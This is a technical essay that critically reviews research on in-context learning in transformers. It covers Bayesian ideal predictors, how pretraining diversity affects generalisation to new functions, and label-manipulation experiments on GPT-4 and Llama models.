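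The general formula follows from the argument used for evenly spread inputs, taken one direction at a time. The matrix Σ*x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalue *λ<sub>j</sub>* measures how much the prompt reveals about the coefficients in direction *j*. If the prompt came from component *m*, the least-squares fit varies around the centre in that direction with variance *σ<sub>w</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²/*λ<sub>j</sub>*, where evenly spread inputs had *T* in place of *λ<sub>j</sub>*. Write *e<sub>m,j</sub>* for the distance between the centre and the fit in direction *j*. Comparing the Gaussian densities gives

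$$\Psi_w(a,b)=\frac{1}{2\sigma_y^2}\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{1+\delta_w\lambda_j}\left(e_{b,j}^2-e_{a,j}^2\right)$$

Prompt error weights the same squared distances by *λ<sub>j</sub>* alone. In the example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so prompt error counts a squared distance in the first direction 100 times as heavily as one in the second. The ideal predictor's weights are 100/101 and 1/2, so it counts the first only about twice as heavily. (Directions that the prompt doesn't cover have an eigenvalue of zero and drop out of both measures, so the formula also works for prompts with fewer examples than coefficients.)

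### When prompt error is still a safe guide

The formula also gives a version of the theorem that tolerates uneven inputs. Take each centre's excess error, the part of its summed squared error that the least-squares fit would remove. Then Ψ<sub>w</sub> can't be negative as long as the excess error of *b* is at least

$$\frac{1+\delta_w\lambda_{\max}}{1+\delta_w\lambda_{\min}}$$

times that of *a*. With evenly spread inputs this ratio is 1, which gives back the published conclusion. In the two-example prompt it is 50.5, so a moderate difference in error guarantees nothing.

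Ordinary random inputs fall in between. For 100 standard Gaussian inputs with 20 coefficients, a standard large-sample approximation puts the eigenvalues between about 31 and 209. The guarantee then applies once the excess error of *b* is about 6.7 times that of *a* if *δ<sub>w</sub>* is 1, or about 2.4 times if *δ<sub>w</sub>* is 0.01. Because the guarantee covers even the case where the errors lie in the worst possible directions, the centre with the lower prompt error will often win with a smaller margin in practice.

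When *δ<sub>w</sub>* is 1, the ideal predictor's weights for these 20 directions are between 0.97 and 0.995, so it treats the directions almost equally. Once a prompt is long enough to determine the coefficients well in every direction, the ideal predictor in effect ranks components by the unweighted distance from each centre to the least-squares fit. Prompt error is a good substitute for that distance only if the inputs vary about equally in all directions.

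### Prompt error and marginal likelihood

What the ideal predictor actually compares is called the marginal likelihood. For component *m*, it is the probability density of the prompt's outputs, averaged over every function in the component:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid m)=\int p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid w)\,p(w\mid m)\,dw$$

By Bayes' rule, a component's weight is proportional to the product of its share of the pretraining data, the density of the prompt's inputs under that component, and the marginal likelihood of the prompt's outputs given those inputs. Prompt error, by contrast, describes only the function at the component's centre.

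The two rank the components in the same order when each component contains a single function and all components have the same noise variance, or when the inputs are evenly spread and the components are equally wide. Otherwise the rankings can differ, as they did for the two-example prompt and for the sparse and dense functions that fitted a prompt equally well.

A marginal likelihood also factors into a series of predictions:

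$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid m)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},m)$$

It scores a component on how well it predicts each output from the examples before it. Each output is unseen when it is predicted, so this score is closer to the usual meaning of "test error" than the quantity in the theorem. The score also depends on how uncertain the prediction was, so a large error has little effect when the component allows for a wide range of outputs.

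### What the numerical checks test

Wang and colleagues present their calculations with four linear components and a ReLU-network target as empirical validation of the theorem. But they computed the weights from the exact formula, which doesn't depend on the proof, so a mistake in the proof could not have shown up in the plots.

The cases also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The centres, such as (5, 5, 5), have a length of about 8.7, but the model requires 1. The model also gives the inputs' typical location a length of 1, but in the test of prompt error the inputs are centred on zero. The prompts contain between 1 and 128 examples, and one or two examples cannot be spread evenly in three dimensions. The preference appears anyway, which is weak evidence that it extends beyond the theorem's assumptions. But the test was easy, because the inputs varied equally in every direction on average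 and the centres were so far apart that their plotted errors run into the hundreds.

The five settings run from *δ<sub>w</sub>* = 1/81 to 81, and Wang and colleagues describe larger values as more noise. But they define *δ<sub>w</sub>* as the spread within a component divided by the output noise, so a larger value means less output noise when the spread is fixed.

A more informative check would train a transformer on Lin and Lee's mixture and give it prompts on which prompt error and marginal likelihood rank the components differently. The two-example prompt would work if the pretraining inputs were spread widely enough that (10, 0) wasn't rare. At the query (0, 1), the ideal predictor outputs −0.68. A model that shifted its estimates correctly but weighted the components by the raw errors of their centres would output about −0.10, a difference large enough to measure in a trained network.

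## Can more varied pretraining make a model learn functions it was not trained on?

The ideal predictor never gives weight to a function that is absent from its pretraining data. If trained networks matched it exactly, more varied pretraining would help only by adding to the functions they can use. But in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer trained on enough linear functions also predicted well on linear functions that weren't among them.

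(Calculations below without a named source are original.)

### Training on a fixed list of functions

Garg and colleagues gave nearly every training sequence its own coefficients. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed list of coefficient vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and built each training sequence from one of them, with new inputs and noise. Each vector had 8 coefficients, each sequence had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Their main transformer had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences regardless of the list's length, so a longer list meant more variety but fewer sequences per function.

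They compared the trained model with two predictors. The first is ideal for the list. It averages the listed vectors *w<sub>i</sub>* and weights each one by its summed squared error on the prompt, *E<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\frac{\sum_i \exp\!\left(-E_i/2\sigma_y^2\right)w_i}{\sum_i \exp\!\left(-E_i/2\sigma_y^2\right)}$$

This is a clear case of the low-test-error preference, with a long list of fixed functions instead of the earlier two. The second predictor is ridge regression, which is ideal when the coefficients can be any vector from the Gaussian distribution.

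With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformer did about as well as the list predictor on listed functions and poorly on new ones. With longer lists it beat the list predictor on new functions by a growing margin, and at around 2<sup>15</sup> (32,768) functions it came close to ridge regression. On vectors halfway between two listed ones, the transformer matched the list predictor with 2<sup>5</sup> functions, did better than the list predictor but worse than ridge regression with 2<sup>10</sup>, and matched ridge regression with 2<sup>15</sup>.

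To match ridge regression, the transformer has to work out coefficients that aren't on the list, even when the list is long. Among 2<sup>15</sup> random vectors with 8 coefficients, the one closest to a typical new vector still has an expected squared error of about 0.8, leaving noise aside. Least squares on 15 noisy examples, the most the transformer has before its last prediction, averages about 0.33, and ridge regression does slightly better.

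The threshold that Raventós and colleagues report, between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>15</sup> functions, marks a change in the effect of additional training data. With 2<sup>10</sup> to 2<sup>14</sup> functions, training on more sequences per function moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it were specialising in its list. Above the threshold, more sequences per function moved its predictions *towards* ridge regression, even though the list stayed the same. The transformer starts to beat the list predictor on new functions far below this threshold, once the list has more than about 2<sup>6</sup> functions.

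The threshold depends on the model and the task. A smaller, 4-layer transformer had a threshold between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup>. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. With 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, the threshold was roughly 2<sup>14</sup>, 2<sup>15</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup>. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of vectors needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

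### What "non-Bayesian" means here

A Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the vectors on the pretraining list gives every other vector zero probability, and no prompt can raise it. This predictor also has the lowest possible training loss. A transformer that departs from it succeeds on new functions but has slightly higher error on the listed ones, which is why Raventós and colleagues call its behaviour non-Bayesian.

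The transformer's predictions are non-Bayesian only relative to a prior limited to the listed vectors. They match ridge regression, which is the ideal Bayesian predictor for a Gaussian prior, and that prior is smoother than the one the training data supply. One possible reason is that the network can't store thousands of vectors precisely and so blurs them. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian predictor that replaced each listed vector with a small Gaussian cloud. They chose the cloud width that worked best on new functions, but the transformer still did better than this predictor.

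They also drew lists from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With long lists, the transformer again came close to the ideal predictor for the distribution the list was drawn from. It therefore seems to learn the general shape of that distribution, which a fixed method for linear regression would not do.

Longer training might still make the model return to the list predictor. With lists below the threshold, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and later drifted towards the list predictor, and the drift started later for longer lists. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw no drift even after 2 million training steps, four times the usual number. They attribute this to a real difference in how the models learn, but drift might still begin with more training than they tried.

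### A million linear functions and a quadratic prompt

Wang and colleagues tested whether the same kind of diversity helps with larger shifts. They trained models on different numbers of linear functions, up to 1,000,000, and tested them on quadratic functions and ReLU networks. Training on more linear functions did not improve performance on either. If the linear functions had 20 coefficients, like those in their main experiments, the threshold should lie between 2<sup>15</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup> functions, and their largest training set had at least 15 times that many.

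Wang and colleagues write that this result refutes the findings of Raventós and colleagues, but the two experiments test different kinds of novelty. Raventós and colleagues changed the coefficients and kept the functions linear, while Wang and colleagues changed the form of the function. A transformer that had switched completely to ridge regression would still produce only linear predictions, so its expected error on a quadratic prompt could not fall below 60. One would therefore expect the flat result if Raventós and colleagues are right.

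The quadratic test could hardly have detected the switch in any case, because the error would be similar before and after it. A model that used one listed vector would typically have an error between 60 and 80. A model that can fit any linear function has an error in the seventies with 100 examples, because it also fits chance patterns in the prompt. The switch could reduce error more on ReLU networks, where a linear function with the right slope halves the error. Wang and colleagues found no gain there either, possibly because even their shortest list was long enough for the model to learn to fit any slope.

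Wang and colleagues have a fair objection to Raventós and colleagues calling their test functions "fundamentally new". The new vectors came from the same Gaussian distribution as the listed ones, so the shift comes only from the list being finite. Wang and colleagues also say that they don't deny generalisation to new task instances.

### How wide a range is enough?

Goddard and colleagues tested a shift between these two, in which the functions were still linear but their coefficients came from a region excluded from training. Every coefficient vector had length 1, so each was a point on a sphere in 10-dimensional space. Training used only the points within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. On a globe, these points would form a cap around the north pole, which would cover the northern hemisphere at 90° and the whole surface at 180°.

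They trained twelve transformers, with caps from 15° to 180°, on sequences of 50 examples, and tested each model in narrow bands at different distances from the pole. Models with caps smaller than about 120° predicted well inside their cap and worse outside it. Models with caps of about 120° or more had low and nearly equal error everywhere, including close to the south pole, which training had left out. With a noise variance of 0.25, this shift happened at about 135°.

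The ideal predictor doesn't show this transition. Given a long prompt, and a little noise to keep Bayes' rule defined, it converges to the allowed vector closest to the true one. For a cap of 120° and a target at 175°, the closest vector is 55° away and has a squared error of 0.85, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The transformer's error there was close to zero. Some models below the transition, with caps of 45° or more, also generalised partly beyond their training range. Models with caps of at least 45° also handled vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had a length of 1.

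A simple calculation suggests why wide caps lead to a general solution. With no examples in the prompt, the best guess for the coefficients is the average vector in the cap. The last column shows how much this guess reduces the error compared with predicting zero.

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the 10-dimensional sphere | Error saved with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 58% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% |
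| 120° | 94% | 0.1% |

At 120°, a model gains almost nothing by adapting to the cap, so training does little to make it treat the missing region differently. Noise makes prior information useful for longer, which fits the later transition in the noisy experiment. But this can't be the whole explanation. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere and adapting to it reduces the error by 6%, yet Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about the same angle. The angle also stayed about the same in models with 2, 3 or 10 layers. They have no theory that predicts it.

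The table also qualifies the main result, because in 10 dimensions a model trained on 120° has to extrapolate to only 6% of all directions.

Specialising has advantages too. With few examples, models trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside their range. For a cap of 15°, simply guessing the central vector leaves a squared error of at most 0.07, while least squares needs about as many examples as there are coefficients to get that low. (Goddard and colleagues' list of contributions describes this as beating the optimal Bayesian solution, but the experiment compares the models with least squares. Inside the cap, nothing can beat the ideal predictor on average.)

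To see how the range and number of training functions interact, they trained another 480 models on lists of 4 to 2,048 vectors drawn from caps of different sizes. With too few vectors, the models failed even inside the cap. With more vectors from a narrow cap, they succeeded only inside it. They succeeded outside the cap only when the list was long and the cap was wide.

The same kind of transition appeared in other tasks:

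- at about 135° for classification, where the output depends only on the sign of *w*·*x*
- at about 60° for small ReLU networks with all 12 parameters drawn together from one sphere
- at about 135° for the same networks with the parameters of each layer drawn from a separate sphere
- at about 105°, though less cleanly, when Goddard and colleagues restricted the inputs instead of the coefficients

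The ReLU result shows that transitions aren't limited to linear functions. But those models were trained and tested on ReLU networks of the same size, so the result isn't evidence that models can generalise to a new class of functions.

### Which directions did training cover?

Hill and colleagues found that models trained on coefficients from a 10-dimensional subspace failed on coefficients perpendicular to it. This is compatible with Goddard and colleagues' findings because even a small cap contains vectors with components in every direction, while Hill and colleagues removed ten directions completely.

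*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of this difference for a single layer of linear attention. In one condition, all training coefficients came from one *r*-dimensional subspace. In the other, half the training sequences took their coefficients from that subspace and half from a second subspace perpendicular to it. The test coefficients came from a subspace between the two, at an angle *θ* to the first.

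With long prompts, the trained layer keeps only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the directions covered by training. After training on one subspace, it loses a share sin² *θ* of the vector's squared length, where *θ* is the angle between the vector and that subspace. This loss is 25% at 30°, 50% at 45° and 100% at 90°. After training on both subspaces, it loses nothing, even though no training function combined the two.

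Suppose there is no noise and each subspace has 5 dimensions, so the outputs have a mean square of 5. Their theorem then guarantees an expected error below 0.5 at every angle if the training prompts have at least 100 examples and the test prompts are no shorter. GPT-2 models trained on two subspaces showed the same pattern, with error falling to nearly zero at every angle as the prompts got longer.

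Kwon and colleagues contrast a union of subspaces with a single Gaussian, which is a little misleading because their Gaussian covers only one of the two subspaces. The best weights for a layer of linear attention depend on the training coefficients only through their covariance matrix. A single Gaussian spread over both subspaces can have the same covariance as the union, and it would then generalise just as well. This layer therefore benefits from the set of directions covered in training, whether or not they are split into separate groups.

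The split could matter for deeper networks, because they can learn to treat the groups as alternatives. However, Kwon and colleagues report a case in which a GPT-2 model did not. They trained it on multiples of three cosine waves, cos(π*x*), cos(2π*x*) and cos(3π*x*), with only one wave in each sequence, and it then predicted sums of the waves with negligible error. A model that could only select the best-fitting wave would leave two thirds of the mean squared output unexplained when all three had equal weight.

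A small example shows the difference between selecting and combining function classes. Suppose a model trains on lines *y* = *wx* and quadratics *y* = *wx*², then receives the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 6, 3 → 12, which come from *x* + *x*². The best quadratic has a lower prompt error than the best line, so a model that selects one class uses the quadratic and predicts about 21.9 at the query 4. A model that combines the classes can add a line and a quadratic to get the right answer, 20. A preference for low prompt error *among the pretraining functions* can't produce 20 unless the model happens to blend the two fits in the right proportion.

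Kwon and colleagues hypothesise that much of the apparent out-of-distribution success of in-context learning comes from test functions that lie within the span of the training functions, meaning that they are sums of multiples of training functions. But lying within the span doesn't guarantee low error. The vectors in Goddard and colleagues' 45° cap span the whole space, yet models trained on them had high errors outside the cap.

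Results from other mixtures also contradicted the hypothesis. Yadlowsky and colleagues saw erratic predictions for sums of a line and a wave. Wang and colleagues trained a model on linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks, but it did no better on linear-plus-quadratic functions than the best model trained on a single class. If it had combined the linear and quadratic classes, its error should have dropped sharply after about 40 examples, which are enough to determine the function's 40 coefficients.

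The number of adjustable coefficients may explain the difference. Kwon and colleagues' three waves have fixed frequencies, so any sum of them has only three unknown coefficients. The waves in Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiment had random frequencies, so weighted sums of a small set of fixed functions can't produce them all. Linear-plus-quadratic functions are weighted sums of fixed functions, but they have 40 coefficients, and the pretraining mixture also contained flexible ReLU networks that might have offered an easier way to fit the prompt. Training on the linear and quadratic classes alone would show whether a model can combine them.

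### When more diversity does harm

More varied training doesn't always help, even if every function is linear. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the error of a linear-attention model trained on functions whose coefficients vary more in some directions than in others. They let the test coefficients vary in a different pattern and could also change the number of distinct training functions.

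Part of the error depends on how well the two patterns match. They write it as

$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K\right)$$

Here *C*<sub>test</sub> is the covariance matrix of the test coefficients, and *d* is the number of coefficients. The matrix 𝒦 depends on the training data, the noise, the prompt length and the number of training functions. Its values are largest in the directions where the training coefficients varied least, so the error is high if the test functions depend mainly on those directions.

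When the test functions matched the training distribution, training on more functions lowered the error. But when the test coefficients lay in directions that were weak in training, the error could fall and then rise as functions were added, or rise throughout. This is probably because more functions give the model a more accurate estimate of which directions matter in training, so it suppresses the weak ones more consistently.

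The strength of this suppression follows from the best weights for such a layer. With noise-free training prompts of *N* examples and a variance of *c<sub>j</sub>* in direction *j*, a layer trained on unlimited functions multiplies the coefficient in that direction by

$$a_j=\frac{c_j}{\left(1+\frac1N\right)c_j+\frac1N\sum_i c_i}$$

when the test prompt is long. Suppose there are 10 coefficients, *N* is 20, and five coefficients have a variance of 1.9 while the other five have 0.1. The layer recovers 76% of a strong coefficient but only 17% of a weak one. A test function that uses only weak coefficients then has a squared error of about 70% of its mean squared output. If all ten had a variance of 1 in training, it would be 13%.

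Letey and colleagues also found that training on the test distribution isn't always best. When the model was trained on few functions, its error could be lower if those functions were concentrated in fewer directions than the test functions, because the model learned those directions well. This advantage shrank as the number of training functions grew.

To test whether the measure works beyond linear attention, they trained a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention on functions with 20 coefficients. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with error across the test distributions. A much simpler measure, *C*<sub>test</sub> multiplied by the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96. Alignment therefore predicted error well in the larger model, but the small difference between the two measures gives only slight support to the exact formula. All of the test functions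 were still linear.

Another way to vary the pretraining data is to include extreme coefficients more often. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) relates the error on shifted tasks to the error on familiar ones. If *π*(*w*) is the density of the training coefficients and *ρ*(*w*) that of the test coefficients, then

$$\text{error under }\rho\;\le\;\max_w\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}\times\text{error under }\pi$$

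The ratio is large when coefficients that are common in the test are very rare in training. Heavier tails in the training distribution make coefficients far from the centre less rare. A standard Gaussian density is about 270,000 times lower at 5 than at 0, while a Laplace density with scale 1 is only about 150 times lower. The paper concludes that heavier tails improve generalisation to distant tasks but harm performance on familiar ones.

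The inequality gives only an upper limit, though, which can be extremely loose. For example, with a single coefficient, a standard Gaussian prior, a noise variance of 1 and 20 evenly spread examples, the ideal predictor shrinks its estimate by a factor of 20/21. If the true coefficient is 5, its expected squared error is about 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a typical training function. The error only doubles even though the density falls by a factor of 270,000. A real network may do worse, because it may not have learned the ideal formula in a region where it rarely trained.

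### Do transformers follow the ideal predictor at all?

Transformers often come close to the ideal predictor on prompts that resemble those in pretraining. The results for short lists are one example, and Lin and Lee found the same for mixtures of tasks, as did *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*.

Transformers depart from the ideal Bayesian predictor in two ways. When the list of training functions is long, the transformer's error on those functions is higher than the ideal predictor's, so the departure shows up in the training loss. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, the training loss does not directly measure the model's behavior outside the cap, because no training sequence came from there. Calling both departures non-Bayesian hides this difference. The first shows a preference strong enough to override part of the training objective, while the second occurs where the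 objective does not directly constrain the model.

On prompts unlike its pretraining data, a network may therefore do better than the ideal predictor, as with wide caps, or worse, as with the line-and-wave sums. More varied pretraining changes how a network responds to such prompts, even when its pretraining data doesn't include the test functions.

### A shape that was missing from training

An experiment on generating data gives stronger evidence against a pure selection account. Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, trained a transformer on prompts that contained sample points instead of input-output pairs, and the model had to generate a new point from the same distribution. The training points came from a drawing of a face with an outline and eyes but no mouth. When the prompt contained points from a smiling mouth, the model generated new points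 along the mouth. A model that could only choose among the parts it had seen would have placed them on the outline or the eyes.

Adibi and colleagues also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a known sampling method called closed-form diffusion. The method starts from a random point *z* and moves it in small steps. At time *t*, between 0 and 1, it gives each prompt point *x<sub>i</sub>* a weight proportional to

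$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-t\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

and uses the weighted average to decide where *z* should go next. Suppose the prompt contains the points 1 and 3. At *t* = 0.5 and *z* = 0.8, they get weights of 69% and 31%, so both influence the next step. At *t* = 0.9 and *z* = 1.5, practically all the weight is on the point 1. The softmax in an attention layer computes exactly this kind of weight, and because the weights depend only on the prompt, the method works for shapes that never appeared in training.

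The result is weaker evidence about learning *functions* because, as Adibi and colleagues acknowledge, the basic version of the method can simply regenerate points from the prompt. To draw a mouth, a model only has to stay near the examples or fill the gaps between them, much as nearest neighbours would. Predicting 4 → 16 from 1 → 1, 2 → 4, 3 → 9 requires a rule that extends beyond the examples. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that the trained model uses them. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn a procedure that takes its content from the prompt, and a complete account of ICL has to allow for this alongside the selection of pretraining functions.

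### New coefficients, new regions and new classes

Sorting the regression experiments by what was new in the test removes most of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Kind of novelty | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coefficients | 2<sup>15</sup> random linear functions | Others from the same distribution | About as good as ridge regression |
| New region, directions covered | Caps of about 120° or more | Rest of the sphere | Low error throughout |
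| New region, directions covered | Caps of less than about 120° | Rest of the sphere | Higher error outside the cap |
| New region, directions missing | Coefficients from one subspace | Perpendicular coefficients | Failure |
| Sums of training classes | Three fixed cosine waves, one at a time | Sums of the waves | Negligible error |
| Sums of training classes | Lines and waves of random frequency | Sums of a line and a wave | Erratic predictions |
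| New class | Up to 2<sup>20</sup> linear functions | Quadratic functions and ReLU networks | No gain from more functions |

More varied pretraining clearly helps with new coefficients, and also with new regions if the training functions cover the relevant directions widely enough. Adding more functions of the old form doesn't help with new classes.

It is harder to say whether the sums form a new class, because that depends on how the three cosine waves are described. If each wave is its own class, their sum belongs to none of them. But the waves can also be treated as three inputs to a linear function, which makes their sum an ordinary linear function with new coefficients. The GPT-2 model's predictions fit this second description. Even when researchers label the functions in their training data, they have to test the model to find out which class it has learned.

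## Do language models learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise old ones?

Nobody can list the tasks in a commercial language model's pretraining data, so researchers need indirect evidence of whether the model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Several groups have looked for it by changing the labels in the prompt.

(Calculations below without a named source are original.)

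In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". According to Lin and Lee, models did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, for prompts of 1 to 32 examples. If the models had been learning the task from the input-label pairs, wrong labels should have hurt their performance badly. The examples seem only to have helped the models identify which familiar task to perform.

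Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one by comparing correct labels, random labels, and correct labels written as meaningless symbols such as 0 and 1. Performance with random labels, which they called task recognition, didn't improve with larger models or more examples, but performance with the symbols, which they called task learning, improved with both. Correct labels worked best, presumably because they let a model both recognise and learn the task.

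Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) state their position in their title, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. In one of their tests, which Wang and colleagues describe, models identified the author of a private message from its style. The messages weren't in the pretraining data, so the models can't have recognised them, but the models may still have learned how to compare writing styles during pretraining.

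Vacareanu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models can learn various linear and nonlinear functions from numbers in the prompt. Wang and colleagues respond to this and all such results by arguing that the pretraining data might have included similar tasks. That is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute for language models, because any success could come from pretraining data that nobody has inspected.

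### Errors that rise before they fall

Lin and Lee derive two predictions about language models from their theory of clustered pretraining data. One is the early ascent described earlier, in which a few examples increase the weight the model gives to a familiar but wrong task before further examples correct the error.

Their main evidence from a language model is a set of GPT-3 results that Brown and colleagues published in 2020. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 was right 76.2% of the time with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The drop with one example fits the theory, but it also fits an older explanation from Xie and colleagues, that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt with examples lowers accuracy at first, even if the model never applies the wrong task.

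Lin and Lee also gave GPT-3.5 a single prompt containing the question "What is the color of apple?", its Korean translation, and then "What is the color of banana?". The model should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. It followed the example's language, while the question itself seems to have triggered question answering. This illustrates how inputs can outweigh an example's output, though one prompt can't show that the error would later fall.

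### When GPT-4 learns to add one

The other prediction is that examples with wrong labels help only when there are few of them. A few can be enough for the model to identify a familiar task and perform it correctly despite the labels. With more examples, the model starts to fit the wrong labels.

Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with sums such as 48(?)73=122, in which every output is one more than the real sum. They told the model to answer directly and scored its answers both as plain addition and as addition plus one. No answer can be right on both counts, so their error rates give the share of each kind of answer:

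| Examples in the prompt | Plain sum | Sum plus one | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With two examples, GPT-4 gave the plain sum about two thirds of the time, even though plain addition fitted neither example. By 16 examples it had mostly switched. (The many other answers at the start include requests for clarification. Lin and Lee print four responses to prompts without examples, and in three of them GPT-4 asked for more information.)

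This looks like a preference for low prompt error that has to overcome a strong habit of plain addition. Plain addition misses every output by 1, while the altered rule misses none. GPT-4 didn't answer half a unit above the true sum, which would be the ideal prediction under squared error if both rules had equal weight. Language models are instead pretrained to predict the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the ideal predictor for that objective gives each of the two answers its own probability.

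However, the switch doesn't follow the simplest version of the theory. If the shares were the weights of two fixed functions, each example would change the log-odds by the same amount. Instead, the log-odds change by about 1.3 per example between two and four examples, 0.4 between four and eight, and 0.05 between eight and 16. The shares are only a rough guide to the weights, since they combine many prompts and depend on how the model turns probabilities into answers. Still, the model seems to retain some preference for plain addition after seeing evidence that should have removed it.

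Lin and Lee call the switch "task learning". But adding one to a sum is hardly a new skill, and GPT-4's pretraining data may well have included puzzles with altered arithmetic. The experiment can't show whether the model constructed a new rule or gave more weight to a rare one it had already learned.

They also extended the random-label experiment beyond 32 examples, using five classification datasets on subjects such as paraphrase, hate speech and the sentiment of poems. They tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-4. With random labels, the error eventually rose, at much shorter prompt lengths than with true labels, so long prompts alone can't explain the rise. The test needed models that could take longer prompts than the ones Min and colleagues had used, so some of the difference in results could come from the models. But the simplest interpretation is that labels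 have little effect in short prompts and a considerable effect in long ones, and that Min and colleagues' prompts would have been too short to show this.

### What success with made-up labels requires

Classifying film reviews as "foo" and "bar", as in the earlier example, takes two steps, *y* = *g*(*h*(*x*)). The function *h* sorts the reviews into cheerful and gloomy, and *g* gives each group its made-up name. With two groups and two names there are only two possible versions of *g*, so one correctly labelled example is enough to identify the right one. Learning *h* from scratch would take many more examples. The model must get *g* from the prompt, but it can reuse *h* from pretraining, so its success doesn't show that it learned a new way to classify reviews.

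Wang and colleagues trained small transformers to find out where the naming step comes from. They made a table of vectors to stand in for words and drew inputs from its first five rows. The label of an input was the vector *s* rows further down, with the same *s* throughout a prompt. If *s* is 60, the label of row 2 is always row 62. With five possible inputs, there is an 89% chance that the query is among the first ten examples, in which case the model can copy the label that followed it.

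They trained three models, with *s* ranging from 50 up to 150, 250 or 450. All three did well when *s* was between 50 and 150. They then tested the models with *s* between 10 and 20 and between 500 and 600, which produced labels that were not in any model's training data. The models trained on wider ranges did better on these labels. The model that retrieved best also had more attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Networks therefore seem to learn to copy when training includes enough different labels.

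A second experiment added a rule that the model had to infer before it could copy. The row of the label was

$$\text{row}(x)=\lfloor 0.4\,w\cdot x\rfloor+s$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and both *w* and *s* stay fixed within a prompt. Estimating *w*·*x* plays the part of judging whether a review is cheerful, and finding the row plays the part of looking up "foo". If the inputs had 20 coordinates, as in the main experiments, about eight classes would cover 97% of them, so a prompt of 50 examples would nearly always contain the label that the query needs.

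This time *s* ranged from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 or 100 to 2,000 in training. Only the model trained on the widest range did well on labels it hadn't seen, such as those with *s* between 3,000 and 3,100. Variety in training mattered much as it did for linear functions, where a model trained on a long enough list of functions could predict ones that weren't on it.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the model with the widest range did no better than the other two. The right label was usually in the prompt, but the model could not identify which examples belonged to the query's class. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can handle unfamiliar labels only if they have already learned the underlying function.

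The quadratic rule is an extreme test because a linear function explains none of its variation and the model's measure of similarity between inputs becomes useless. A linear function explains 60% of the variation in a cubic rule, so testing that rule would show whether an approximate measure of similarity still helps.

The result for unseen labels is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of their own view that models reuse pretraining functions. No pretraining function had an output in rows 3,000 to 3,100, yet the model produced such outputs correctly. It reused a procedure that takes its content from the prompt, as did the model that drew a mouth after training on a face without one.

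### Tests on Llama models

Wang and colleagues tested whether the same limits apply to real language models, using Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. They began with familiar tasks (antonyms, countries and capitals, and translation from English into French and German) but spelled the answers backwards. For example, the right answer for translating "cat" into French would be "tahc", the reverse of "chat". Llama more often reversed the query itself, which here would give "tac".

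Wang and colleagues reason that reversing a given word is more common in text than working out an answer and then reversing it, so the model does the more familiar task. That may be right, but it is odd evidence for a low-test-error preference, because the model used the function with the higher prompt error. Reversing the query gives the wrong answer for practically every example in the prompt, while translating and then reversing is right for all of them. Either familiarity mattered more than fit to the prompt, or Llama couldn't carry out the better function. The second is a real possibility because the answer starts with the last letter of the translation, so to answer directly, the model has to find the translation and spell it backwards before it writes anything.

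### A random classifier over word vectors

The most direct test used a rule that almost certainly wasn't in Llama-3-8B's training data. The model stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of its 128,256 tokens. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 of these vectors and used a random matrix to give each one ten scores. The highest score determined which of ten fixed tokens was the label. Llama had to infer this rule from examples, and its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

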